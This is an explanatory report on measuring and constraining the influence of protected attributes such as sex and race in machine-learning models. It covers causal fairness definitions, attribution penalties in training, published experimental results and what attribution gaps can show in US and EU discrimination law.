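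Counterfactual fairness counts every effect of the attribute as unfair, while path-specific fairness counts only the effects along certain causal paths. *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) defines discrimination as an effect along "disallowed" causal pathways, and people have to choose which pathways are disallowed. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) puts this into practice by correcting the variables on unfair paths, removing the part of each variable that the attribute caused along such a path. According to *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), path-specific fairness is the same as counterfactual fairness if the unfair paths include every path from the attribute to the decision.

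The table shows how the linear model would have to change under each judgement about its two paths.

| Paths judged unfair | Corrected score | Weight on sex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2A + 0.5M | 0.2 |
| Direct path only | 0.5M | 0 |
| Path through career breaks only | −0.1A + 0.5M | −0.1 |
| Both | −0.3A + 0.5M | −0.3 |

Zero attribution is the right target in only one of the four cases. In the last two, the model has to use sex to cancel an effect that reaches the score through career breaks.

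Some researchers think causal analysis adds little. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. In their experiments, two simple algorithms were fairer, more accurate and faster than three designed for counterfactual fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes the equivalence. In the linear example, it can fail if female applicants have longer career breaks only because they are older. The score 0.5M is then counterfactually fair, since sex does not influence M, but women's average score is still 0.3 higher than men's, so the lender will usually decline them more often. The two criteria agree only when there is no spurious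 difference between the groups.

### Labels that properly depend on the attribute

Sometimes a model should have a large cross-label gap. Suppose a model classifies pelvic scans as showing prostate cancer, hip fracture or no abnormality. For a man with a certain scan, it gives probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. For a patient with no prostate but the same signs of a fracture, the probability of prostate cancer should be zero, and the other two should rise to about 33% and 67%. The odds of fracture against no abnormality are 1 to 2 for both patients.

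Here sex has a very large influence on the log-odds of prostate cancer against fracture, and none on the log-odds of fracture against no abnormality. Forcing the first influence towards zero would make the model diagnose women with a disease they cannot have, or overlook it in men. The probability of a fracture rises by three percentage points, but only because the probabilities must add up to one.

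*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) cites prostate cancer screening as a case in which medical researchers consider it acceptable to use protected attributes, but the paper does not endorse the practice. The relevant fact is whether the patient has a prostate. A hospital that recorded this directly would not have to infer it from sex and would make fewer mistakes with transgender patients.

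An auditor therefore needs a reason to expect a particular gap. For a diagnosis, the obvious check is whether the model's output is more strongly related to sex than the true diagnosis is.

### Introduced unfairness

Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, turn this comparison into a measure. For any quantity V, they take the difference between the averages of the two groups:

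gap(V) = average of V in group A = 1 − average of V in group A = 0

If Y is the true label and Ŷ the prediction, the introduced unfairness is

|gap(Ŷ)| − |gap(Y)|

A positive value means the model has widened the difference between the groups. For a model with several labels, an auditor can treat each label as a separate yes/no outcome. The auditor should also look at the signed gaps, because the absolute values hide direction. A model that turned a five-point advantage for men into a five-point advantage for women would score zero.

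A model can introduce unfairness just by turning small differences into yes/no answers. In one of Ashurst and colleagues' examples, 80% of male job applicants have a degree in mathematics and 20% in statistics, and the shares are reversed for women. Mathematicians pass a hiring test 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so men's pass rate is only 1.2 percentage points higher than women's. A model that outputs the probabilities 0.51 and 0.49 reproduces this gap. A model that must predict pass or fail, and is trained to be right as often as possible, predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail, which widens the gap between men and women to 60 points.

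The other cause is missing information about the protected attribute. Suppose a music school wants to predict who will pass its final exam. Men and women are equally talented and pass the final exam equally often. The only input is the result of an initial test that is slightly biased against women. All talented men pass this test, but only 90% of talented women do. Untalented people of either sex pass it 5% of the time. In the final exam, 95% of talented people and 5% of untalented people pass. The table shows the best possible predictions of the chance of passing the final exam, with and without sex as an input.

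| Model | Group | Passed initial test | Failed initial test | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without sex | Men | 0.905 | 0.095 | 0.52 |
| Without sex | Women | 0.905 | 0.095 | 0.48 |
| With sex | Men | 0.907 | 0.050 | 0.50 |
| With sex | Women | 0.903 | 0.136 | 0.50 |

Without sex as an input, the model introduces a gap of four percentage points that the exam results do not have. With it, the model can account for the fact that a woman who failed the initial test is more likely to be talented than a man who failed it, and the gap disappears. An audit based on the attribution of sex would wrongly rank the first model as fairer, because that model doesn't use sex at all, while in the second, being a woman raises the log-odds of passing by about 1.1 for those who failed the initial test.

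Ashurst and colleagues prove that giving a model the protected attribute removes any incentive to introduce this kind of gap, under certain conditions:

- The training loss must be one that rewards predicting the average outcome for people with the same inputs. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, both do.
- The model must make the best possible predictions from its inputs, which a real model only approximates.
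- Nobody may turn the predictions into yes/no decisions with a fixed threshold. If the school admits everyone with a prediction above 0.5, it admits 52.5% of men and 47.5% of women, with or without sex as an input. It could preserve the result by admitting each person with a probability equal to the prediction, but few applicants would accept a lottery.

The result also applies to groups and gives no guarantee for individuals. Women who pass the initial test get a slightly lower prediction when sex is an input to the model, 0.903 instead of 0.905. A model that matches the true labels also inherits any unfairness in them. If the examiners were biased against women, a model with no introduced unfairness would reproduce their bias.

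Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random causal models with six variables in which missing information about the attribute could cause introduced unfairness. It exceeded 0.01 in 16% of them. Real datasets don't come from random models, so the share in practice could be higher or lower.

A smaller overall gap can also hide new unfairness on one path. In another of their examples, degrees in mathematics and statistics are equally valuable and both deserve a score of 5, but reviewers add a point for men and subtract one for women. Most mathematicians are men and most statisticians are women. A model trained on these scores without sex as an input gives mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4. The gap between men and women falls from 2 points to 0.72, but all of it now passes through the degree. This is another case of induced discrimination, and path-specific fairness can miss it. Someone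 who had declared the path through degrees fair because degrees are relevant to the job would have approved the model.

### The dispute over race and sex as causes

All these causal definitions treat race or sex as a variable whose value can be changed while the rest of the causal model works as before. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this misunderstands what sex and race are. A causal diagram assumes modularity, meaning that each arrow represents a separate mechanism that could change without affecting the others. The Berkeley diagram has an arrow from sex to choice of department, so it assumes that sex would still be the same thing, with the same other effects, if it did not affect choice of department.

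Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion to illustrate the problem. Belief in the resurrection, attendance at Sunday Mass and acceptance of the pope's authority are part of what being Catholic is, not effects of it. If someone tries to measure the effect of being Catholic on some outcome while holding these constant, it is unclear what is left to measure. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the same is true of sex. People's view of mathematics as a male subject is part of the social meaning of sex, so comparing men and women within the mathematics department does not isolate sex. They would replace causal diagrams with diagrams of what makes up a social category, and then debate which ways of acting on that category are wrong.

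Kasirzadeh and Smart reach a similar conclusion by asking what race would have to be for the counterfactual to make sense. If races do not exist, as some philosophers hold, there is nothing to change. If race is a product of history and unequal power, changing one person's race while leaving society alone makes little sense. Only the view that race is a set of biological traits fits the counterfactual easily, and they regard that view as scientifically outdated. They add that "the same person, but white" could describe many different people, because someone has to decide which of the person's other characteristics stay the same, and different choices can give different answers. They do not reject counterfactuals entirely, but want developers to state these choices.

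One reply, which Kasirzadeh and Smart attribute to Kusner and colleagues, is that researchers can experiment on an aspect of race, such as how other people perceive it. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that there is no agreed perception of race. This objection seems hasty. A researcher who changes the name on a job application knows exactly what has changed. They can measure how employers respond without settling what race is, although the experiment measures only the effect of the name.

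Traag and Waltman offer a broader defence, arguing that people reason about race and gender as causes all the time. People can consider what would have happened if a white person had been Black, they argue, even though nobody could make that change. They add that the difficulty is not special to race, since it is just as unclear what else would change if a scientific paper had been more interdisciplinary. They admit that they have no definitive answer. Their defence works against the complaint that nobody can change a person's race, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise a different objection. They accept that a change need not be physically possible, but argue that even an imagined change can replace the thing being studied with something else, as removing a hydrogen atom from water leaves something that is no longer water.

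Traag and Waltman's best point is that social roles change slowly. Within one society over a few years, the meaning of sex may be stable enough for its effects to be measurable, even if they would differ elsewhere. Lenders usually use a model within one society and for only a few years.

The dispute hardly affects the simple experiment on a model's input. The sex field can be changed on its own, and in the linear example, changing it moves the score by 0.2 whichever account of sex is correct. The total effect of 0.5 is much more open to challenge, because it depends on a claim about how the applicant's life would have gone if their sex had been different. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument also changes how we should interpret the 0.2. If taking time out to raise children is part of what it means to be a woman in the lender's society, then a model that penalises career breaks is already treating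 women differently because of their sex, and the weight on the sex field measures only some of that treatment.

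## Turning the comparison into a training constraint

A developer who finds that sex influences some of a model's labels more than others can try to remove the difference through training. The usual method is to add an attribution penalty to the training objective. This term grows with a chosen attribution or with the difference between two attributions, so training favors weights that predict well and keep the penalty small.

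### Three forms of the constraint

Write φₖ(x) for the attribution of the protected attribute A to the logit of label k, for a person with inputs x. The strictest form is a bound on the cross-label gap for every pair of labels:

|φᵢ(x) − φⱼ(x)| ≤ ε for all labels i and j and all inputs x

The tolerance ε is the largest gap the developer accepts. Ordinary training minimizes a loss and cannot enforce a hard limit, so in practice developers replace the bound with a penalty that applies once a gap exceeds ε, such as the sum of max(0, |φᵢ − φⱼ| − ε)² over all pairs. In the loan model, the gradients for the woman with m = 1 are −1 for approve, 0 for refer and +1/2 for decline, so the three gaps are 1, 3/2 and 1/2. With a tolerance of 0.9, the first two are too large, and the penalty is 0.1² + 0.6² = 0.37.

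A developer can instead penalize the average size of the gaps:

objective = prediction loss + λ × average over people of Σᵢ<ⱼ (φᵢ − φⱼ)²

The penalty weight λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for smaller gaps. An average is easier to train on than a bound, but it can hide a few badly treated people. If one applicant in a hundred has a gap of 3 and the rest have none, the average squared gap is 0.09, the same as if everyone had a gap of 0.3.

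The simplest form ignores the comparison between labels and pushes every attribution of A towards zero:

objective = prediction loss + λ × average over people of Σₖ φₖ²

### Softmax models

In a softmax model, requiring every gap to be zero at every input has the same effect as requiring zero attribution, so comparing labels adds nothing. When every gap is zero, A can only shift all the logits by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

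The same is true of the squared penalties if the developer applies them to probabilities. For any K numbers,

Σᵢ<ⱼ (φᵢ − φⱼ)² = K Σₖ φₖ² − (Σₖ φₖ)²

The attributions to the probabilities sum to zero, so the last term disappears, and penalizing the gaps with weight λ is the same as penalizing the attributions with weight 3λ. For the woman in the loan model, the squared gaps between her three probability gradients sum to about 0.35, three times the sum of the squared gradients, which is about 0.12.

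The comparison does make a difference when the developer exempts some pairs of outputs from the constraint. In a model that reads pelvic scans, for example, sex should affect the odds of prostate cancer against a fracture. The developer could exempt that pair and constrain only the difference between sex's influence on fracture and its influence on no abnormality. A penalty on every attribution would not allow this.

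Training cannot enforce the condition at every input, because the penalty acts only on the examples the model sees during training. The attribute may still have influence on other inputs.

### Separate yes/no outputs

With separate sigmoid scores, a model can equalize attributions at a nonzero value by increasing the attribute's influence where it was small. Suppose that, for the bank that offers credit cards, overdrafts and mortgages, being a woman subtracts 2 from the mortgage logit and doesn't change the other two. If all three logits are zero for a man, a woman's score is 0.12 for a mortgage and 0.5 for each of the others. Subtracting 2 from the other two logits as well would make the attributions equal, and the model would satisfy the bound by treating women worse.

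The average-gap penalty has a milder version of this fault. If training minimized only the squared gaps and could adjust the three attributions freely, gradient descent would move all three to their average, −2/3. A woman's score would then be 0.34 for every product, which is higher than before for a mortgage but lower for a card or an overdraft. The prediction loss may counteract this change, but it won't if the bank's past decisions also disfavoured women. For separate outputs, the developer should penalize the attributions themselves, or at least bound them as well as the gaps.

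### One training step

To see how a penalty changes a model, let two of the loan model's weights vary. The approve logit is 2m + u·A·m², the decline logit is −m + v·A, and the current values are u = −1 and v = 1/2. The training example is a woman with m = 1 whose correct label is approve. The developer penalizes only the gap between approve and decline, with λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1. The step goes as follows:

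1. Run the model. The probability of approve is 0.629, so the prediction loss is −log 0.629 = 0.46.
2. Compute the attributions by differentiating the logits with respect to A. They are −1 for approve and +1/2 for decline, which gives a gap of −1.5.
3. Add the penalty, 0.1 × 1.5² = 0.225. The objective is now 0.69.
4. Differentiate the objective with respect to u and v. The prediction loss contributes −0.37 and +0.14, and the penalty contributes −0.30 and +0.30.
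5. Move each weight against its derivative. The new values are u = −0.93 and v = 0.46, and the gap shrinks to −1.39.

Here the prediction loss and the penalty both push the gap toward zero. If the woman's correct label had been decline, the prediction loss would have contributed +0.63 and −0.86, and the gap would have grown to −1.59 despite the penalty. To keep the gap from growing on that example, λ would have to be above about 0.25.

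The fourth step makes attribution penalties take a lot of computation, because a gradient attribution is already a derivative and the software has to differentiate it again. For a yes/no attribute, the software can instead run the model once with A = 0 and once with A = 1 and penalize the difference between the outputs. This takes less computation because it needs no second derivative.

### The cost of computing attributions during training

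Integrated gradients require more computation because every example needs a gradient at many points along the line from the comparison point to the example. In *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, Liu and Avci (2019) used 50 points, which increased training time from one minute to 30. With 10 points, training took six minutes.

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, avoid most of this computation with a method called expected gradients. For each example, they draw one comparison point from the training data, pick a random position on the line between the two, and compute a single gradient there. Each estimate is noisy, but the noise averages out over many training steps.

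The noise in a one-point estimate can be useful for a protected attribute. The exact attribution may be zero because positive and negative gradients cancel along the line between the two people. Squaring the one-point estimate before averaging prevents this cancellation, because the average is then zero only if the gradient is zero wherever the two people differ in A.

Other shortcuts can make a fairness penalty miss some applicants. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) introduces 𝒳-Gradient, which needs one gradient and measures contributions relative to an input of all zeros. The paper reports 0.0086 seconds per training step on a large image classifier, compared with 1.12 seconds for expected gradients with 32 comparison points. But if the data code women as 0, sex gets no attribution for any woman, so the penalty leaves out half of the applicants.

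The extra computation is harder to avoid with large language models. Wang and colleagues measured the time and memory needed to explain one prediction by Qwen3-4B, a fairly small model. A plain gradient took 0.24 seconds and 20 gigabytes, while integrated gradients took 1.8 seconds and 102 gigabytes. In their training experiments, they used integrated gradients only for racial bias in the much smaller BERT.

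### Choosing the penalty weight

The penalty weight λ has no natural scale. Liu and Avci tried powers of ten up to 10⁸ and settled on a million. This weight is reasonable because the attributions are small; an attribution of 0.001 adds 1 to the loss. A common rule of thumb, repeated in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022), is to choose λ so that the prediction loss and the penalty have the same order of magnitude.

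This only gives a starting point, and the developer still needs a criterion for choosing among the trained models. Liu and Avci chose the weight with the best F1 score, which measures how well the classifier finds toxic comments but not how fair it is. Erion and colleagues, who wanted smoother explanations of images, took the model with the smallest penalty among those within 10% of the original accuracy. Wang and colleagues used the harmonic mean of accuracy and a fairness score, which is low if either is low. Their approach seems the most sensible for a fairness constraint, provided that the fairness score measures outcomes and not the attribution that training reduced.

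### Penalties on identity words

*Right for the Right Reasons* (2017) was an early proposal to train models on their own explanations. An expert marks the inputs that should not matter, and training penalizes the model's gradients with respect to them. The paper suggests fairness as a future use, but its penalty can miss a protected attribute's influence. It adds up the log probabilities of all the labels before taking the gradient, so opposite effects on different labels can cancel. With two labels, the penalty is zero whenever each has a probability of one half, however strongly the input affects them. A protected attribute is most likely to change the decision in these borderline cases.

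Liu and Avci add the penalties of the labels after squaring, which prevents this cancellation:

objective = prediction loss + λ Σ꜀ Σᵢ (aᵢᶜ − tᵢᶜ)²

Here aᵢᶜ is the integrated-gradients attribution of word i to label c, and tᵢᶜ is the target the developer sets for it. For identity words such as "gay" or "lesbian", the target is zero. The formula allows any number of labels, but the experiments had only two, toxic and not toxic. Every other experiment described below also had only two labels, so none of these experiments tests a cross-label constraint where it would differ from an ordinary limit on influence.

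The training data were 95,692 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, of which 9.7% were toxic. A classifier trained without the penalty gave "I am gay" a 91.5% probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 8.5%. A classifier trained with the penalty gave them 14.1% and 14.4%.

For a broader test, Liu and Avci inserted identity words into template sentences, such as "Being [identity] is wonderful", and measured how much each word's error rates differed from the overall rates. The table gives the sum of these differences over all the words.

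| Training method | Accuracy on Wikipedia | False positive differences | False negative differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5% | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| Every identity word replaced by one token | 93.9% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attribution penalty | 95.8% | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The penalty removed nearly all of the difference without reducing accuracy, whereas replacing the words lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. Liu and Avci suggest that replacement also deletes useful information. They could also repair an already trained classifier with two more passes through the data.

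The template test favours the method because its sentences differ only in the words whose influence the penalty suppresses. It cannot show whether the classifier treats real comments about different groups equally well. Liu and Avci also note that their classifier gives little weight to an identity word even when someone uses it as an insult, and that a person has to write the list of words to penalise.

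Wang and colleagues tested the idea on real comments in 2025, using newer attribution methods and language models. For race, gender and religion, the penalties consistently reduced the differences between groups in the share of toxic comments the model missed. Accuracy usually fell only slightly, and combining a penalty with an older method of reducing bias worked better than either alone. These results are more convincing than those from templates, but the researchers chose a separate model for each fairness measure, so a developer who needs one model to do well on all of them could see smaller gains.

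They also checked whether the penalties had spoiled the attributions as a diagnostic. In BERT, occlusion still identified biased predictions after training.

### A bound on the importance of race

The closest published relative of a bound at every input comes from Picchiotti and Gori (2021), in *Logic Constraints to Feature Importances*. They divide the size of each attribution by the largest one for the same person, so that importance runs from 0 to 1, and require the protected attribute's importance I to stay below a limit c. The penalty for exceeding it is

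max(I − c, 0) / (1 − c)

They trained a small neural network on the Adult income data, with race as the protected attribute and c = 0. As they raised the penalty weight, switching a person's race stopped affecting the predictions, and the network still ranked people by income about as well as before. The gaps between the groups shrank but did not close, because other features still carried information about race.

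To fix this, they also constrain those features, each with a weight equal to λ times its correlation with race. This narrowed the gaps further. The method is crude, though, because a feature correlated with race can also be a legitimate reason for a decision, and the penalty suppresses that legitimate use along with the feature's use as a proxy for race.

### Penalties on direct effects

Leaving the protected attribute out of the model makes its attribution zero, but the model can still reproduce the attribute's direct effect through proxies. Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou (2020) designed a penalty for this situation in *Counterfactual fairness: removing direct effects through regularization*. Only the penalty uses the protected attribute, and only during training. The model never receives it as an input.

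Before training, they estimate each person's propensity score b, the probability of belonging to the protected group given the other features. At every training step, they fit a small regression to the model's current scores. In its simplest form it is

score ≈ α₀ + α₁b + βA

The coefficient β measures how much the scores differ between the groups among people with the same b. The penalty is β² plus a term that keeps α₁ from growing too large. The objective is (1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × penalty, and the researchers raised λ from 0 to 0.975.

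In the simulated data, it was known which features were only proxies and which carried a real indirect effect. As λ rose, a logistic regression's weights on the proxies fell towards zero, but it kept its weights on the features that really affected the outcome. With a demographic parity penalty instead, the weights ended up far from those that had generated the data.

The table shows results on two real datasets, Adult and a private set of 71,809 bank customers. The protected attribute was gender in Adult and being over 50 in the bank data. The parity gap is the difference between the groups' rates of favourable predictions.

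| Data and model | Parity gap | Predictive performance |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, boosted trees | 0.10 to 0.06 | accuracy 0.85 to 0.83 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.09 to 0.07 | accuracy 0.82 to 0.81 |
| Credit risk, boosted trees | 0.28 to 0.09 | precision 0.96 to 0.89 |
| Credit risk, logistic regression | 0.05 to 0.04 | precision 0.86 to 0.85 |

Precision here is the share of approved customers who do not default. A fall from 0.96 to 0.89 means that defaults among approved customers rise from 4% to 11%, an increase few lenders would consider small. The remaining parity gaps are expected because the method deliberately leaves indirect effects alone. The method depends on the developer having measured the legitimate features. Any effect that passes through an unmeasured variable counts as direct, and the penalty removes it.

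The same team also proposed a penalty on SHAP values in *Fairness by Explicability and Adversarial SHAP Learning* (Hickey, Di Stefano and Vasileiou, 2020). They imagine an outside auditor who cannot see the lender's model and fits a simple model to its scores. Their penalty is the sum of the squared SHAP values of the protected attribute in the auditor's model, a linear regression with that attribute as its only input. The attribute's coefficient in such a regression is the difference between the two groups' average scores, so the method penalizes a failure of demographic parity. It does not measure the attribute's influence inside the lender's own model.

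On the private credit data, a weight of 0.9 pushed every score above the approval threshold of 0.85. The model therefore approved everyone, which eliminated the differences between age groups in approval rates, both overall and among good customers. With a weight of 0.7, the age groups' overall approval rates differed by 3.5 percentage points, and the model still distinguished between customers, although less well than before.

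### Equalizing all attributions between groups

Two methods from 2026 penalize differences between groups in the attributions of every feature. They test whether a model reaches its decisions in the same way for each group, not whether the protected attribute influences some labels more strongly than others.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, published in March, call their penalty Group Counterfactual Integrated Gradients (GCIG). For each group and each true outcome, they compute the average person. They explain every prediction twice, using as the comparison point first the average person of one group and then that of the other, both with the same true outcome as the person in question. After scaling each set of attributions to the same overall size, they penalize the distance between the two:

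V(x) = ‖ IG(x; average of group 0) − IG(x; average of group 1) ‖

The full training objective also penalizes violations of equalized odds. With 8 or 16 points per line, training takes roughly 8 or 16 times as long as usual.

The table compares ordinary training with the full method on four standard datasets. The equalized-odds gap is the sum of the differences between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate.

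| Dataset | Attribution disparity | Equalized-odds gap | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.190 to 0.066 | 0.333 to 0.120 | 0.830 to 0.833 |
| COMPAS | 0.193 to 0.034 | 0.023 to 0.023 | 0.967 to 0.967 |
| Adult | 0.191 to 0.054 | 0.142 to 0.141 | 0.669 to 0.676 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.169 to 0.057 | 0.076 to 0.062 | 0.538 to 0.534 |

The attributions became much more alike on all four datasets, but the equalized-odds gap fell substantially only on German Credit, which has 1,000 people and where the result varied widely between repetitions. The fall may also be due to the equalized-odds penalty. Popoola and Sheppard tested the two penalties separately only on COMPAS, where neither changed the equalized-odds gap. The F1 score of 0.967 on COMPAS is suspiciously high for predicting reoffending, which models usually get right about two-thirds of the time, so one of the inputs may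 directly reveal the outcome.

Across 140 trained models, the equalized-odds gap explained only 6% of the variation in attribution disparity. Popoola and Sheppard reasonably conclude that error rates and explanations measure different things. A developer therefore can't rely on fixing one to fix the other.

GCIG can be large even when the protected attribute has no influence. For example, a model might score applicants by adding two features, without using sex. If the average man has feature values of 0 and 1 and the average woman has 1 and 0, an applicant with a value of 2 for both features has attributions of 2 and 1 relative to the average man, and 1 and 2 relative to the average woman. After scaling, the distance between these two sets of attributions is 0.63. The GCIG penalty would therefore change this model, while a penalty on the attribution of sex would not.

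### The joint output and attribution penalty

In November 2026, Özbulak and colleagues turned their comparison of group contributions in medical-image models into a penalty. Among people with the same true outcome, let Δ be the gap between a group's average score and the overall average, and Δₖ the part of it that comes from internal feature k. With a linear last step, the parts add up to Δ, so

|Δ| ≤ Σₖ |Δₖ|

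The left side is the output gap and the right side is the attribution gap. A small attribution gap guarantees a small output gap, but the reverse is false. The cancellation ratio measures how much the contributions offset one another:

C = 1 − |Δ| / Σₖ |Δₖ|

If two features contribute differences of +0.4 and −0.3, the output gap is 0.1, the attribution gap is 0.7 and C is 0.86. The training objective adds both gaps, averaged over groups and outcomes, to the prediction loss, each with its own weight. It also divides the attribution gap by the number of internal features, so that the penalty does not grow with network size.

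Özbulak and colleagues trained their 960 models using three existing penalties on outputs (MeanEodd, Fairret and DiffEodd), each with and without the attribution penalty. The protected attribute was gender for the skin lesions and race for the glaucoma scans. The table shows the best equalized-odds difference each method reached while keeping accuracy close to that of ordinary training.

| Images | Output penalty | Equalized-odds difference, in percentage points | Reduction | Cancellation ratio |
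|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | MeanEodd | 5.52 to 4.20 | 23.9% | 0.74 to 0.35 |
| Skin | Fairret | 5.90 to 3.79 | 35.8% | 0.63 to 0.45 |
| Skin | DiffEodd | 5.99 to 3.67 | 38.7% | 0.78 to 0.44 |
| Glaucoma | MeanEodd | 8.30 to 6.09 | 26.5% | 0.73 to 0.46 |
| Glaucoma | Fairret | 8.34 to 7.17 | 14.0% | 0.68 to 0.29 |
| Glaucoma | DiffEodd | 7.20 to 6.55 | 9.0% | 0.83 to 0.44 |

Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on sick and healthy patients, changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The attribution gap fell by between 42.5% and 82.0%.

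The improvement is consistent, but the comparison gives the joint penalty an advantage. Each output penalty had five settings, while each joint penalty had 25, because the researchers combined five weights for one term with five for the other. They picked the fairest setting using the test data. The best of 25 settings will tend to look better than the best of five, even if the extra penalty does nothing. Part of the reduction of 9.0% to 38.7% may come from this selection. A fair test would give both methods the same number of settings and choose among them on separate data.

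Even if the whole reduction is real, it does not show that constraining the protected attribute alone would work. These models did not receive gender or race as inputs, so the penalty could not act on their attributions. It acted on all the internal features, including any proxies, and compared groups on a single output. A cross-label constraint instead compares one input's influence across outputs. If a model never receives the protected attribute, that constraint is always zero and has no effect. GCIG differs from a cross-label constraint in the same respects, and its full method also directly penalizes unequal error rates.

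*You shouldn’t trust me* (2020) reports that researchers have produced models that stayed unfair even though the protected attribute had a low attribution. A developer who trains with any of these constraints therefore still needs to test the model's outcomes separately.

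## What the comparison can prove in a discrimination case

Discrimination law covers two kinds of conduct. The first, called disparate treatment in the US and direct discrimination in Europe, is treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. The second, called disparate impact in the US and indirect discrimination in Europe, is applying a neutral rule that burdens one group without a good enough reason. A cross-label gap can be useful evidence of disparate treatment but is of little use for showing disparate impact.

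Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 makes it unlawful to refuse to hire someone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate on similar grounds in "any aspect of a credit transaction". *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), quotes a 2015 Supreme Court definition of disparate impact, which covers practices that have a "disproportionately adverse effect on minorities" and no legitimate rationale.

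Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

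### Influence as evidence of disparate treatment

The words "because of" make disparate treatment a claim about causes, which an auditor can test by running the model. In *Conscientious Classification*, d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta (2019) suggest computing what amounts to the marginal direct effect, the average change in the output when the auditor switches the protected attribute. They consider this measure enough to establish disparate treatment.

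A non-zero result is good evidence that the model uses the attribute, because nothing else changed. It is not enough to prove a violation, because the claimant must also have suffered some disadvantage and the law sometimes permits the use of an attribute. ECOA, for example, lets a statistically sound credit-scoring system consider age as long as it does not count an elderly applicant's age against them. An auditor checking this rule needs the sign of the attribution as well as its size.

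A result of zero is much weaker evidence. American employers and lenders usually leave race and sex out of their models because including them risks liability, so the attribution is zero by construction. A lender that uses postcodes to exclude a racial group is still discriminating intentionally, even if its model leaves out race. If a model includes the attribute along with close correlates, retraining alone can change the audit result.

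### Changed scores and changed decisions

A smaller influence can change many decisions even when a larger one changes none. Suppose two branches of a lender use the invented loan model and always follow the label with the highest logit. Each has 1,000 female applicants, all with an income of m = 1 at the first branch and m = 0.1 at the second. The table compares each woman with a man who has the same income.

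| Branch | Man's logits (approve, refer, decline) | Woman's logits | Gap (approve minus decline) | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (m = 1) | 2, 0, −1 | 1, 0, −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Second (m = 0.1) | 0.2, 0, −0.1 | 0.19, 0, 0.4 | −0.51 | 1,000 |

At the first branch, the score for approval is 3 higher than the score for decline if the applicant is a man and 1.5 higher if the applicant is a woman, so both are approved. At the second branch, the lead for a man is only 0.3, so a gap of just over 0.3 between men and women is enough to turn every woman's approval into a decline. An audit that tolerates gaps of up to 0.9 would fail the first branch and pass the second.

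None of the women at the first branch lost a loan because of her sex, but they could still have a claim if the lender also sets interest rates by the probability of approval, which is 62.9% for them and 84.4% for the men. ECOA covers every aspect of the transaction, including the interest rate.

Under Title VII, an employer is liable if sex was a motivating factor in an employment decision, even if other factors also played a part. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision without that factor, it is still liable, but the court cannot award damages or order it to hire the claimant. It is unsettled how courts would apply this rule to one input of a statistical model.

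### A hiring audit that looked for changed decisions

In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (August 2026), Barach tested ways of finding the individual decisions that protected attributes had changed. The study used the COMPAS data and the Adult income data, where a high income stood in for advancing to the next stage of hiring. For each dataset, Barach trained a logistic regression whose inputs included the protected attributes, which in Adult were sex, race and whether the person was over 40.

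The audit scores each person twice, first with their own attributes and then with those of a "privileged" group, and keeps the other inputs fixed. A decision counts as changed if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Among the 14,653 people in the Adult test set, the decision changed for 8.0%. Only 0.90% were rejected but would have advanced with the privileged group's attributes.

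Barach then compared the AUC of several signals for picking out the changed decisions.

| Signal | AUC on Adult |
|---|---|
| Size of the change in score | 0.963 |
| Closeness to the threshold | 0.883 |
| Membership of a disadvantaged group | 0.672 |
| Protected attributes' share of total attribution | 0.265 |

The last signal did worse than guessing, with an AUC below 0.5. Barach attributes this to the signal ignoring how far each person is from the threshold. Someone far below the threshold can have a high protected share and no chance of advancing, while a small contribution from the protected attribute can decide the outcome for someone near it.

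Barach concludes that auditors should not rank decisions by raw attribution size either. The loan example supports that advice, but the experiment tested only the share. In a linear model, the signal that performed best is itself an attribution that uses the privileged group as the comparison point. If the study's score points are probabilities in per cent, as seems likely, the shape of the sigmoid also helps this signal, because the same change in log-odds produces a larger change in probability near 50%.

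The AUC of 0.963 is less impressive than it looks, because the signal uses the same two scores that define a changed decision. Barach also reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest score changes finds 55% of the wrongly rejected people, compared with 6% for a random review. But an auditor who has both scores can list all of the roughly 130 wrongly rejected people without reviewing those 730 decisions to find about half of them.

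The study's definition of the privileged group is also a problem. The model advanced 12.8% of people, and more than half of them would have failed with that group's attributes. Age may be the reason, since the study treats people over 40 as disadvantaged although older people often earn more. Switching three attributes at once could then hide discrimination, because a woman of 50 might gain from being treated as a man and lose as much from being treated as younger.

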